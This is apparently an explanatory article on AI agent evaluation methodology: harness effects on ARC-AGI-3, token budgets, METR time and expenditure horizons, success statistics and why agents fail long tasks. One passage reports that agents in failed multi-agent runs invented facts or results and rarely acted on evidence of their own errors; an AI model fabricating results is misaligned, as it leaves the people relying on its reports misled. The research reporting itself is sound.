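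ARC-AGI-3 is an extreme example of how much the harness can affect a score. The agent plays unfamiliar games without instructions, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, at different settings for how much the model reasons. With both harnesses at the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%.

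On the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between actions and uses compaction, which condenses earlier material when the conversation gets too long. OpenAI had already argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that such features matter. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once the harness kept its reasoning and used compaction. Before that, the model had to work out the game again after every action, and the oldest actions disappeared from its history as the run went on. OpenAI has an interest in a harness that raises its models' scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra confirm that the effect is large.

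The 62.7% is the right figure for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because they all use the same interface. The 99.9% is better for estimating what a customer can get from Astra with the features OpenAI provides. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, uses scores from two different harnesses. On the same harness, Astra scores 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

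However, the same harness can put some models at a greater disadvantage than others. A model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the harness discards that reasoning than a model that writes everything down. ARC Prize replies that a truly general AI should be able to cope with the Standard harness. That is a reasonable requirement for general intelligence, but someone deciding whether to use Astra at work has no reason to discard its earlier reasoning.

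With the Provider Adapter, Astra also scores too close to the maximum to show the effect of more reasoning. Its scores at six reasoning settings ranged only from 96.7% to 99.9%, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness.

### When the budget runs out

A run can be ended by a limit on tokens, dollars or time. A token limit is the easiest to reproduce. A dollar limit is closer to what users care about, but the amount of work it buys changes whenever prices do. A time limit makes the score depend on how fast the provider's servers are.

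An agent that runs out of budget scores zero, the same as an agent that can't do the task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* caps each task at 2.5 million tokens. Under this cap, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six tasks that AISI estimates would take an expert more than eight hours. Without the cap, it also solved the sixth on every attempt, so the cap caused its failures on that task.

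AISI keeps the cap because without it the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate their time horizons, and because a constant limit makes models easier to compare. But AISI finds that recent models benefit most from larger budgets. A fixed cap therefore understates their ability more than that of older models, which could make progress look slower than it is.

METR checks its token limits by recalculating each agent's results as if every run had stopped earlier, counting unfinished runs as failures. If the score levels off well before the limit, more tokens probably wouldn't help. A rise near the limit is harder to interpret, because an agent that can see its remaining budget may submit whatever it has when the budget is nearly gone. The score for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code hadn't clearly leveled off at 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million. The time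 horizon barely changed, which is much better evidence that 8 million was enough than the recalculated scores alone.

### The expenditure horizon

A pass/fail score at one arbitrary budget is a poor measure of open-ended optimization, where more spending can keep improving the result. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed measuring an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human at smaller budgets and less at larger ones.

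METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

Measuring the horizon requires an estimate of how long people's improvements took. Two prolific contributors estimated that they had spent about 140 hours on six improvements that together made training 9.8% faster, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a model estimate the work behind each contribution from its code and discussion, and corrected those estimates upward because they were lower than the contributors' own. METR settled on about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,500 at $150 an hour.

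If A(x) is the agent's percentage speed-up after spending x dollars, the expenditure horizon is the x at which

A(x) = x / 2,500.

METR ran six models once each, with a limit of $10,000 and five days per run. Each run started from a record set in March 2026. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest, which corresponds to a speed-up of about 1.3%, and GPT-5.5 reached $2,300, or about 0.9%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 got $0. They had seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR measured their solutions again, because training times vary from run to run and the best of many measurements is usually a lucky one.

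The estimates depend heavily on the assumed human cost:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

For Opus 4.8, a tenfold change in the assumed cost of human work changes the spending at which people catch up by a factor of 120, and at the lowest assumed cost GPT-5.5 comes out ahead. Opus 4.8 gained little from its first few hundred dollars and later stalled at around 1.4%, so people overtake it almost at once if their work is cheap but need about $14,400 if it is expensive. The $14,400 figure exceeds the planned $10,000 per run, so it depends on how the agent's curve would have continued.

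Each model had only one run, so the results also can't show how much a second run would have differed. METR's error bands cover only the noise in measuring each solution. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and would have rejected other changes as too closely fitted to the exact target.

METR thinks its harness was wasteful, since experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. But a cheaper harness would probably not change the horizons much. If Opus 4.8 reached its 1.3% for half the money and then stopped improving, people would still need $3,300 to match it.

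These results suggest that these agents, working alone, added little to the speedrun compared with the roughly $250,000 of human work METR estimates has gone into it. The result doesn't cover people working with agents, and The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR didn't test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. The budgets were also modest by some developers' standards. A $10,000 run typically leaves $1,000 to $3,000 for the model after the cost of experiments, while OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work per day in October, at list prices.

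### One success or every success

Suppose an agent passes a task with probability p and its attempts are independent. In k attempts, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the probability that all k succeed is p^k. An agent with p = 0.5 therefore has an 87.5% chance of passing at least once in three attempts and a 12.5% chance of passing all three times.

Real attempts are less independent than this. METR looked at tasks close to GPT-5's time horizon, which would take a person 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 always passed about a third of them, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it passes the mixed tasks half the time, its overall success rate is still 50%, but three attempts give different results:

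| Measure | Independent attempts | GPT-5's pattern | Useful for deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success per attempt | 50% | 50% | How much finished work to expect from single runs |
| At least one success in three | 87.5% | 62.5% | Whether to run several attempts and keep the best |
| Three successes in three | 12.5% | 37.5% | Whether to rely on the agent without checking each result |

If a team has good tests, it can have an agent try three times to write a faster program and discard the failures, so it can use the chance that at least one attempt succeeds as its measure. The same measure matters for assessing misuse, since an attacker may need only one success. But a company that wants an agent to process its payroll every month needs it to succeed every time.

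Keeping the best of several attempts works only if someone can recognize it. If the grader passes 5% of bad work, an agent that cannot do a task still has a 64% chance of at least one pass in 20 attempts. Three attempts also use three times the budget of one, so a fair comparison would give the single attempt three times the budget.

### Three out of ten and six out of ten

Expensive runs leave evaluators with few attempts. AISI tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step network range that it estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole range in 3 of 10 runs, with up to 100 million tokens per run. A later version of the model completed it in 6 of 10.

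The success rate appears to have doubled, from 3 out of 10 to 6 out of 10, but ten runs give only a very rough estimate of it. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the exact 95% interval is about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, three or more successes would occur only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 65%, three or fewer would be equally rare. For 6 successes, the interval is about 26% to 88%, so any true rate from 26% to 65% is consistent with both results.

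Comparing the two rates directly is more informative than checking whether their intervals overlap, because intervals can overlap even when the rates differ. If the two versions were equally good and their nine successes fell randomly among the 20 runs, a gap of at least three successes, in either direction, would occur 37% of the time. The completion counts alone are therefore weak evidence of improvement.

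However, the later version also completed AISI's second range in 3 of 10 runs, which no model had done before. The number of steps completed is also useful evidence. On The Last Ones, the earlier Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 although it never finished.

Reports also need to identify the exact model version. Epoch AI found that some people considered Mythos Preview no better than GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks because they were looking at an early version's results. On The Last Ones, the early version and GPT-5.5 each finished 3 of 10 runs.

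If the true completion rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. At 100 million tokens per run, those 84 runs would use up to 8.4 billion tokens, and the result would still apply to only one range.

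## Calculating a time horizon from passes and failures

After running and grading an agent, an evaluator has two numbers for each task: how long it takes a human and the share of attempts the agent passed. METR fits a curve to about 230 such pairs and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR can't read this length directly off the results because the suite has few tasks of any one length, and an agent may always pass one five-hour task and always fail another.

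### From pass rates to a curve

If an agent passes three of eight attempts at a two-hour task, the task enters the calculation with a length of two hours and a success rate of 37.5%. Each attempt counts only as a pass or a failure. When Kwa and colleagues used partial scores instead, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon came out at nearly two hours rather than about one, because averaging a score of 50% is easier than matching a person's score on half of its attempts.

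The next step is to replace each task length t with its base-2 logarithm, log₂ t, so that each doubling of length adds one unit. One hour and two hours are then as far apart as eight and sixteen. On an ordinary scale, a suite that goes up to 30 hours would squeeze every task under an hour into the first thirtieth of the axis, and the curve would have nearly the same value at one minute as at 30 minutes. Logarithms also suit human times because people's times for the same task tend to differ by a factor rather than by a fixed number of minutes.

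The curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(b(log₂ t − log₂ H))).

Here p(t) is the predicted chance that the agent passes a task of length t, and H is the 50% time horizon. When t equals H, the exponent is zero and p is one half. Each doubling of task length multiplies the agent's odds (its chance of passing divided by its chance of failing) by e^(−b), where b is the steepness. If b is 0.6, every doubling cuts the odds by about 45%.

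METR writes the same curve with natural logarithms and a slope β, so b = β × ln 2, or about 0.69β. Putting β from METR's data into the formula above without converting it gives a curve that is too steep.

METR chooses the H and b that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Each attempt contributes the logarithm of the curve's probability for the actual outcome. A failure contributes −0.69 if the curve predicted a 50% chance of success, and −6.9 if it predicted 99.9%. Because the second penalty is ten times as large, a few surprising failures on easy tasks can change the whole curve.

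The fit also gives less weight to tasks that have many similar tasks in the suite. METR's suite has about 80 families of similar tasks, with between one and 20 tasks in each, and a task from a family of n gets a weight of 1/√n. Each task in a family of 16 counts a quarter as much as a task that is the only one in its family, so the whole family counts as much as four such tasks. This is a compromise between treating the 16 tasks as 16 separate pieces of evidence and treating them as one. Dropping the weights changes time horizons by less than 10%.

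This method is a simplified form of item response theory, which statisticians use to analyze school tests. The usual version estimates each question's difficulty from the answers of everyone who took the test. METR instead sets a task's difficulty equal to the logarithm of its human time. METR can therefore fit each agent's curve separately, so adding a new agent doesn't change the older agents' time horizons. However, the curve can't correct for a task that is much easier for agents than expected from its human time.

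### The 80% and 99% horizons

The same curve gives the task length for any success rate q:

t = H × 2^(−ln(q/(1 − q))/b).

An agent with H = 4 hours and b = 0.6 has an 80% horizon of about 48 minutes. For an 80% success rate, q/(1 − q) is 4, and ln 4 is 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the horizon is 2.31 doublings below four hours. For 99%, q/(1 − q) is 99, so the horizon is 7.66 doublings below four hours, or about 1.2 minutes.

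A flatter curve (a smaller b) widens the gap between these horizons, even if the 50% horizon stays at four hours:

| Steepness b | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 92 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 0.6 | 48 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| 0.4 | 22 minutes | 5 seconds |

Someone who needs an agent to succeed four times out of five would therefore find the top-row agent much more useful than the bottom-row one, even though the two look equal on a chart of 50% horizons.

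Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a b of about 0.54 to 0.69. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. This is a difference of about a factor of ten, which implies a b of about 0.41.

The 99% horizon depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. Suppose an agent fails one time in 200 even on trivial tasks, so its real chance of passing is 0.995 times the curve's value. For the agent with b = 0.6, this shortens the 50% horizon by only about 1% but cuts the 99% horizon from 71 seconds to 32. Measuring a 99% horizon directly would require very many short, fault-free tasks. Even with one attempt at each of 300 different one-minute tasks, the standard error at a 99% success rate is about 0.6 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish 98% from 99% reliably.

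### What the confidence interval covers

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a bootstrap, randomly resampling its results at three levels:

1. Draw families at random, putting each one back after drawing it, until there are as many as in the original suite. Some families appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all.
2. Within each chosen family, draw tasks in the same way.
3. Within each chosen task, draw the agent's attempts in the same way, then recalculate the weights and fit the curve.

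Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the resulting time horizons as the interval. Sampling whole families matters because an agent that is good at one task in a family is probably good at the others. Sampling only attempts would treat the existing tasks as the only ones that matter and make the interval much too narrow.

The interval therefore shows how much the time horizon might have changed if METR had written other tasks of the same kind, or if the agent had been luckier or unluckier. It often extends a factor of two in each direction. Lee's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours, is especially wide because this agent was near the limit of what the suite can measure.

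The bootstrap interval leaves out errors in the human times, which the bootstrap treats as exact. It also assumes the logistic curve has the right shape and the graders were right about every pass. It doesn't cover the effect of a different harness, or the possibility that the suite as a whole is easier for agents than the work a reader cares about.

The trend across models is more certain than any one model's time horizon. If the suite's five-hour tasks are unusually easy for agents, the time horizon of every strong model will be too high, but much of this shared error cancels out when models are compared with each other. Kwa and colleagues estimate that time horizons have doubled every 207 days since 2019, with an interval of 166 to 240 days.

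For the same reason, two models with overlapping intervals may still clearly differ in ability. A fair comparison would calculate both models' horizons on the same random set of tasks, then repeat this with many random sets to see how often each model has the longer horizon. METR's published intervals don't show this because METR resamples separately for each model, but its raw data are public, so anyone can do the calculation.

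### The March 2026 correction

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In a note later that month, METR (2026) explained the change and tested how much other choices in the calculation matter.

The mistake was a penalty on steep curves. Statisticians often add such a penalty, called regularization, to stop a curve from taking an extreme shape when there is little data. METR's program chose the curve that maximized a measure of fit minus β², which made all the curves slightly too flat. METR has now made the penalty so small that it has no practical effect.

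A flatter curve lengthens a strong agent's 50% horizon because most of the tasks are shorter than that horizon. Suppose the results on those tasks show that an agent passes 80% of one-hour tasks. The curve then falls to 50% at 5.0 hours if b = 0.6, and at 5.7 hours if b = 0.55, which makes the horizon 16% longer. The penalty tended to make a weak agent's horizon too short because most tasks are longer than that horizon. It also lowered 80% horizons for models in general. Time horizons published before 3 March, including the 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, use the old calculation, so they aren't exactly comparable with later ones.

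METR paid particular attention to Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% horizon at the time. Some of these values are calculated from percentages in the note:

| Calculation for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| All attempts at tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes | 9 hours | Over 2 hours |
| Same steepness for every model | 8.4 hours | 96 minutes |
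| Public tasks left out | 7.2 hours | 51 minutes |
| Adjusted for random errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours | 76 minutes |
| Public tasks left out, and adjusted for random errors | 5.3 hours | 61 minutes |

In the second row, giving the agent better results oddly shortens its 50% horizon by three hours. This happens because Opus 4.6 sometimes fails tasks that should be very easy for it. A steep logistic curve would give such failures a probability near zero, so the fit flattens the curve, which then reaches 50% only at a much longer task length. Without those failures, the curve can be steeper. The 12-hour figure therefore depends partly on how the agent does on tasks of a few minutes, although those results are weak evidence of whether it can do 12-hour tasks.

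Giving every model the same steepness avoids part of this problem. METR tested the different curves by leaving out one task family at a time, fitting each curve to the rest, and predicting the results on the missing family. Curves with a shared steepness gave the best predictions, which suggests that the suite has too little data to estimate a separate steepness for each model.

The public tasks matter because they include all five machine learning research tasks from RE-Bench. Claude Opus 4.5 had passed between 0% and 50% of its attempts at each of four of these tasks, while Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at three of the four and 86% at the other. The improvement could be a sign of contamination, though Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorization. Opus 4.6 also does well on similar optimization tasks elsewhere. METR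 thinks the results more likely show that a handful of tasks can change a time horizon by hours.

Random errors in task lengths tend to make the best agents look too good. If METR records a six-hour task as 20 hours long and an agent passes it, the agent gets credit for a 20-hour task. Some errors go the other way, but the tasks with the longest recorded lengths are more likely to be overestimates. To estimate the effect, METR added more random errors to the lengths, measured how the time horizons changed, and extrapolated back to what the horizons would be with no errors. This is speculative, and METR can't rule out a reduction in time horizons of anywhere from 0% to 60%. In a simpler test, capping every task length at eight hours lowers recent models' 50% horizons by only 10% to 15%.

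All of these alternatives give a 50% horizon below 12 hours but within the interval of 5 to 66 hours. They don't establish that the published figure is too high, because METR didn't test ways to account for people's failed attempts. Including those attempts would raise time horizons, as ErnestScribbler found, and offset much of the reduction.

### Common misreadings

The hours in a time horizon measure how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Kwa and colleagues also calculated a 50% horizon for their human baseliners and got about 1.5 hours, although most of them could have worked on a task for up to eight hours. Many gave up early because the pay encouraged them to move on to tasks they were more likely to finish. The 1.5 hours is therefore a poor estimate of what people can do. Agents have passed it, but that doesn't show that they are better than professionals.

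An agent with a four-hour horizon can still fail shorter tasks and pass longer ones. With b = 0.6, the example agent fails about 23% of one-hour tasks and 8% of 15-minute tasks, and it passes about 35% of eight-hour tasks. These are averages over many tasks, so the agent may fail a particular 15-minute task every time.

A 50% horizon of eight hours, a full working day, does not mean that agents can do half of all jobs, or all of them. METR explains that eight hours is how long the tasks would take a newcomer, that most of the tasks involve software, and that they have clear instructions and automatic grading, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR expects time horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

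### Is human time a good measure of difficulty for machines?

The calculation assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for agents. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise METR's tasks but reject this assumption. They argue that how long a task takes a person depends on too many unrelated things. Counting the words in a passage takes longer if the passage is longer or in an unfamiliar script, and answering a question takes longer if the person doesn't know the subject. Bob Dylan wrote some songs in an afternoon, while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for years, so it isn't clear what the human time for writing a song would be.

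METR's chart gave GPT-4 a horizon of four minutes. Marcus and Davis say that one could probably assemble two sets of word-counting and question-answering tasks, one taking people 30 seconds on average and the other 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would pass half of each. If so, the four-minute figure depends on which tasks METR chose, and nobody can use the chart to predict which tasks agents will be able to do.

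The song example is weaker than the others because METR uses only tasks with a defined goal, and the people it times stop when they reach that goal. Their times still vary, but METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts take between about a third of and three times the task's true length.

Kwa and colleagues also found that human time is strongly related to agents' success. Across their tasks, the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in average success rates (R² is 0.83 in their chart and about 0.80 in their text). If human time had little to do with success, R² would be close to zero.

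However, the tasks range from one second to 30 hours, and almost any sensible measure of difficulty would separate a multiple-choice question about file names from a long software project. The full range covers 16.7 doublings, while one to eight hours covers only three. If the line and the scatter around it were the same everywhere and tasks were spread evenly, human time would explain only about 14% of the variation among tasks of one to eight hours. Fithian's finding that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes also suggests that human time is a much better guide over the whole range than within a small part of it.

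The time a task takes humans also doesn't fully explain how hard it is for agents. Kwa and colleagues compared each model's success on a task with the success the curve predicted from the task's length. The differences had an average correlation of 0.38 between models, so tasks that are unexpectedly hard for one model tend to be unexpectedly hard for others.

They also tested a change that made a task harder for people. The original task was to find a fact in "the AR report" among a collection of documents. The changed version gave the files meaningless names and didn't mention the report in the question, and people's time rose from 24 to 53 minutes. On a curve with b = 0.6, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 should have dropped from 34% to about 21%, but it rose to 50%. With the original instructions, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the document was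 called the "ARA report", and guessed. With about a hundred runs in total, the rise from 34% to 50% could be chance, but the gap between 21% and 50% is harder to explain that way.

A different suite can also change the result substantially, as Marcus and Davis predicted. One version of GPT-4 had a time horizon of 1.2 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 8.6 minutes on METR's own tasks, while o1 had 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and 39 on METR's tasks. Part of the difference comes from the annotators' estimates of SWE-bench task lengths, but readers still can't assume that a time horizon from one suite applies directly to another.

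The objection is therefore strong against using a time horizon to predict success on a particular task, but weaker against using it to compare models on the same suite. Even an imperfect measure of difficulty can show that a newer model does better than an older one, and it can show a trend if the suite's mix of tasks doesn't distort the scale too much. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots with every set of time horizons so that readers can check for this distortion, especially when a suite adds longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues include such diagnostics in an appendix to their November 2026 report.

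In OpenAI's data on its own research work, agents' success varied with both the length and the kind of task. In October 2026, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That drop fits a curve with b of about 0.46, which is close to the steepness of METR's curves. But agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Differences in length could explain part of this gap, but to explain all of it at that steepness, the coding tasks would have to be more than 30 times as long as the monitoring tasks. A team deciding whether to give an agent a piece of work would therefore do better to look first at how agents do on similar work, and then at how long it would take a person.

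## Why success falls as tasks get longer

METR's logistic curve describes how success falls with task length but doesn't explain why. The cause matters to anyone using an agent, because retrying helps if the agent failed by chance, but not if the task contains a step the agent can't do.

### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work and an even chance of completing Tuesday's would then complete both only a quarter of the time. Its success rate at a task of length t is

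S(t) = 0.5^(t/H),

where the 50% time horizon H acts as a half-life, as in radioactive decay. Doubling the task's length squares the success rate. Ord's reasoning was that a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any of them fails the whole task. If so, agents rarely recover from their mistakes.

Ord withdrew the idea in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had used a more flexible curve, the Weibull, which can be written as

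S(t) = 0.5^((t/H)^k).

With k = 1, this is Ord's original model. With k below 1, each further minute is less risky than the one before. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6. For an agent with a four-hour horizon, the three curves give:

| | Constant failure rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Logistic, b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 3.5 minutes | 12 seconds | 1.2 minutes |
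| 80% horizon | 77 minutes | 36 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Success at 1 hour | 84% | 74% | 77% |
| Success at 8 hours | 25% | 35% | 35% |
| Success at 32 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 14% |

The 80% horizons are evidence against a constant failure rate across the whole suite. A constant rate would make every agent's 80% horizon about a third of its 50% horizon, but the measured ratios range from a quarter down to a tenth. Very long tasks would give a clearer answer. On 20 different 32-hour tasks, the example agent should pass about three if the logistic curve is right and probably none if the rate is constant. Short tasks are less useful because the two predictions are so close. At 15 minutes, the logistic curve predicts 92% success and a constant rate predicts 96%, and telling these apart reliably would take about 300 tasks with almost no faults.

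The Weibull and logistic curves are harder to tell apart. Even with 32-hour tasks, it would take more than 250 of them. Ord notes that the two curves fit METR's data about equally well, although the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth as long as the logistic's. He therefore considers 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

People's success falls more slowly than a constant failure rate predicts. They succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant failure rate predicts 0.4%. (Ord's 2025 paper gives 6.25%, because it halves the success rate at each doubling of task length instead of squaring it.) The slower decline may be because people are better at correcting mistakes, but Ord points out that combining results from people of different ability would also flatten the curve.

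### One curve, several explanations

Mixing tasks of different difficulty has the same effect on an agent's curve. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent's average success rate is 36% at eight hours and 25% at 16 hours. If every task had the same constant failure rate, doubling the length would square the success rate, and 36% would drop to 13%. The failure rate is constant within each task here too, but it seems to fall as tasks get longer because nearly all the successes from eight hours on are on easy tasks.

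A constant rate can also appear without such a process. For example, an agent might fail only when a task contains a step it can never do, with such steps occurring at random, on average once in 5.8 hours of human work. The share of t-hour tasks without such a step is then 0.5^(t/4), which is Ord's curve with a four-hour half-life. But the agent always passes or always fails any given task, and adding easy work to a task wouldn't lower its success rate.

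The failure rate per step can also be constant when an agent recovers from errors. An agent that makes a serious mistake in 10% of steps and never repairs one completes 30 steps about 4% of the time. If it repairs four out of five mistakes, its failure rate is still constant but falls to 2% per step, and it completes 30 steps about 55% of the time.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this ambiguity is general. Whenever an agent's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, its logistic curve could come either from tasks that each have a constant failure rate or from tasks in which the rate rises. A better fit to the same curve can't show how the failure rate changes within tasks, so Ord's later conclusion that it declines doesn't follow from the data he cites.

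Running each task twice can help show whether the failure rate is constant or rises within tasks. If it is constant, an agent is as likely to pass a four-hour task twice as an eight-hour task once, because the total time at risk and the difficulty are the same. On the logistic curve in the table, that probability is 35%. If the rate rises, both runs should succeed more often than that. A rising rate makes each task's success curve steeper, so the average curve can stay this flat only if tasks differ a lot in difficulty, and then two runs of the same task usually end the same way. GPT-5 gave the same result every time on most tasks near its horizon and would pass both runs about 42% of the time, which suggests a rising rate.

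Zhao applied this idea to METR's published runs and found no model with clear evidence of a falling rate. The results pointed to a rising rate for all five leading models in the TH1 data and for nine of the ten leading models in the TH1.1 data. When he used only the TH1.1 tasks that METR had timed people on, the results pointed to a rising rate for none of the ten, perhaps partly because fewer tasks remained.

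The analysis also treats an eight-hour task as a four-hour task that continues for another four hours. If difficulty for agents grows faster than the time a human needs, the results would look the same even if the risk of failure did not rise during a run. To rule this out, researchers would have to build the same task at several lengths and run each version repeatedly.

### Comparing a long task with its parts

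Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a way to check whether agents fail long tasks more often than their performance on the parts would predict. A designer divides the task into stages that can each be checked, then starts the agent at each stage with all earlier stages correctly completed. The model, harness and tools stay the same throughout. If q_i is the agent's success rate at stage i, the predicted success rate for the whole task is

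P_expected = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

The designer then runs the whole task from the beginning and calculates the *horizon residual*,

Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed).

An agent that completes each of four repairs 80% of the time should complete all four 41% of the time. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, it succeeds about a quarter as often as predicted, and the residual (the natural log of predicted success divided by actual success) is 1.41. A residual of zero would mean that the agent fails more often on long tasks only because they contain more chances to fail. A negative residual could mean that it learns during the run or recovers from its mistakes.

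The estimate needs many runs. Even with 50 attempts at each repair and 50 at the whole task, the fourfold gap in this example would have a 95% interval from about 1.7 to 10. The result also depends on how the designer sets up the stages. An agent that starts at "update the API" is told that the API needs updating, which it would have to work out for itself in the whole task. Part of the gap may therefore come from not having that hint.

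The 10% is invented, because Peng and colleagues propose the measurement but don't perform it. None of the nine earlier studies they compare makes the full comparison either, so nobody knows how large the residual usually is. The nearest evidence they cite comes from ChainSWE, a benchmark of 100 chains of related bugs. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from correct code, but 36.5% when they built on their own earlier changes. This is good evidence that an agent's earlier work can make later work harder.

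Agents failed 663 times on later bugs in the chains. In 318 of those failures, the same agent had fixed the bug when it started from correct code. Not all 318 can be attributed to the earlier changes, because an agent's results vary from run to run. In the other 345, the agent had also failed when starting from correct code, so task length isn't needed to explain about half of the failures.

Another benchmark, SWE-Milestone, seems to show a larger effect. Agents scored about 80% or more on separate milestones, but the best score for continuous work was 38%. Subtracting one figure from the other would overstate the effect, because three required milestones at 80% each would already give 51%. The designers would first have to multiply the success rates along each chain of milestones, then compare the result with the score for continuous work.

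Of the experiments Peng and colleagues describe, one by Sinha and colleagues most directly tests how an agent's history affects its later answers. Sinha's team edited the record of the agent's previous answers, changing only the share that were wrong and keeping the format and number of turns fixed. Agents made more mistakes when the history contained more errors. Errors early in a task can therefore raise the failure rate later in it, but the experiment used an artificial task, tracking a running total or similar state, so the effect in real projects may be larger or smaller.

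### Where long runs go wrong

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Success held steady or fell slowly at first, then dropped sharply. The sharp drop came after very few additions on website tasks and much later on operating system and database tasks.

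If each added part had the same chance of failure, success would instead fall most at the start (80%, 64%, 51%, 41%). The sharp drop therefore suggests that later parts are riskier. But one addition can involve several steps, and the added parts may be harder in themselves. The study doesn't calculate the success rate that results on the individual parts would predict, so it shows where the drop occurs but not that length caused it.

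The team also had a model label the causes of failure, and concluded that planning mistakes and lost or ignored information are the main causes in long tasks. On 40 failed runs, the model's agreement with one human annotator was 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between two human experts was only 0.61. The labels are useful for finding problems to investigate, but the boundaries between them are uncertain. The team also claims that stronger models alone are unlikely to solve these problems, but didn't test this.

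*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traces errors to their origin in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the 88 runs where position could be compared, the error that led to failure occurred at a median of 18% of the way through the run. The most common errors were wrong decisions made with adequate information (42%), followed by invented facts or results (26%).

In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence of the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only seven. When an agent detected a problem, it usually changed its next action but kept the mistaken belief. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough to correct it in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have made the same error again.

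These results fit Ord's original suggestion that agents recover badly from errors, but they can't establish it, because Wang, Wen and colleagues studied only failed runs. Their sample excludes any error that an agent repaired on its way to success. Failures also appear to start early partly because the method looks for the earliest error that contributed to the failure. If every run had three such errors at random points, the first would come at a median of 21% of the way through. An AI model did the annotation. Most of the runs were also short, so day-long projects may fail differently.

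Some of the failures weren't caused by the agents. In 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge, and in 25 of these the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Anyone diagnosing long runs should check for such crashes before deciding which agent caused a failure.

### Improvement during a run

Length also gives an agent time to improve its work. *EdgeBench* (2026), from the AI team at ByteDance, measures this on 134 tasks in science, software, mathematics and other fields. Agents work for at least 12 hours and can submit their work to a hidden grader, which returns a score or other feedback. The benchmark records the best score so far throughout the run. Averaged over all tasks, the score S after t hours closely follows

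S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β).

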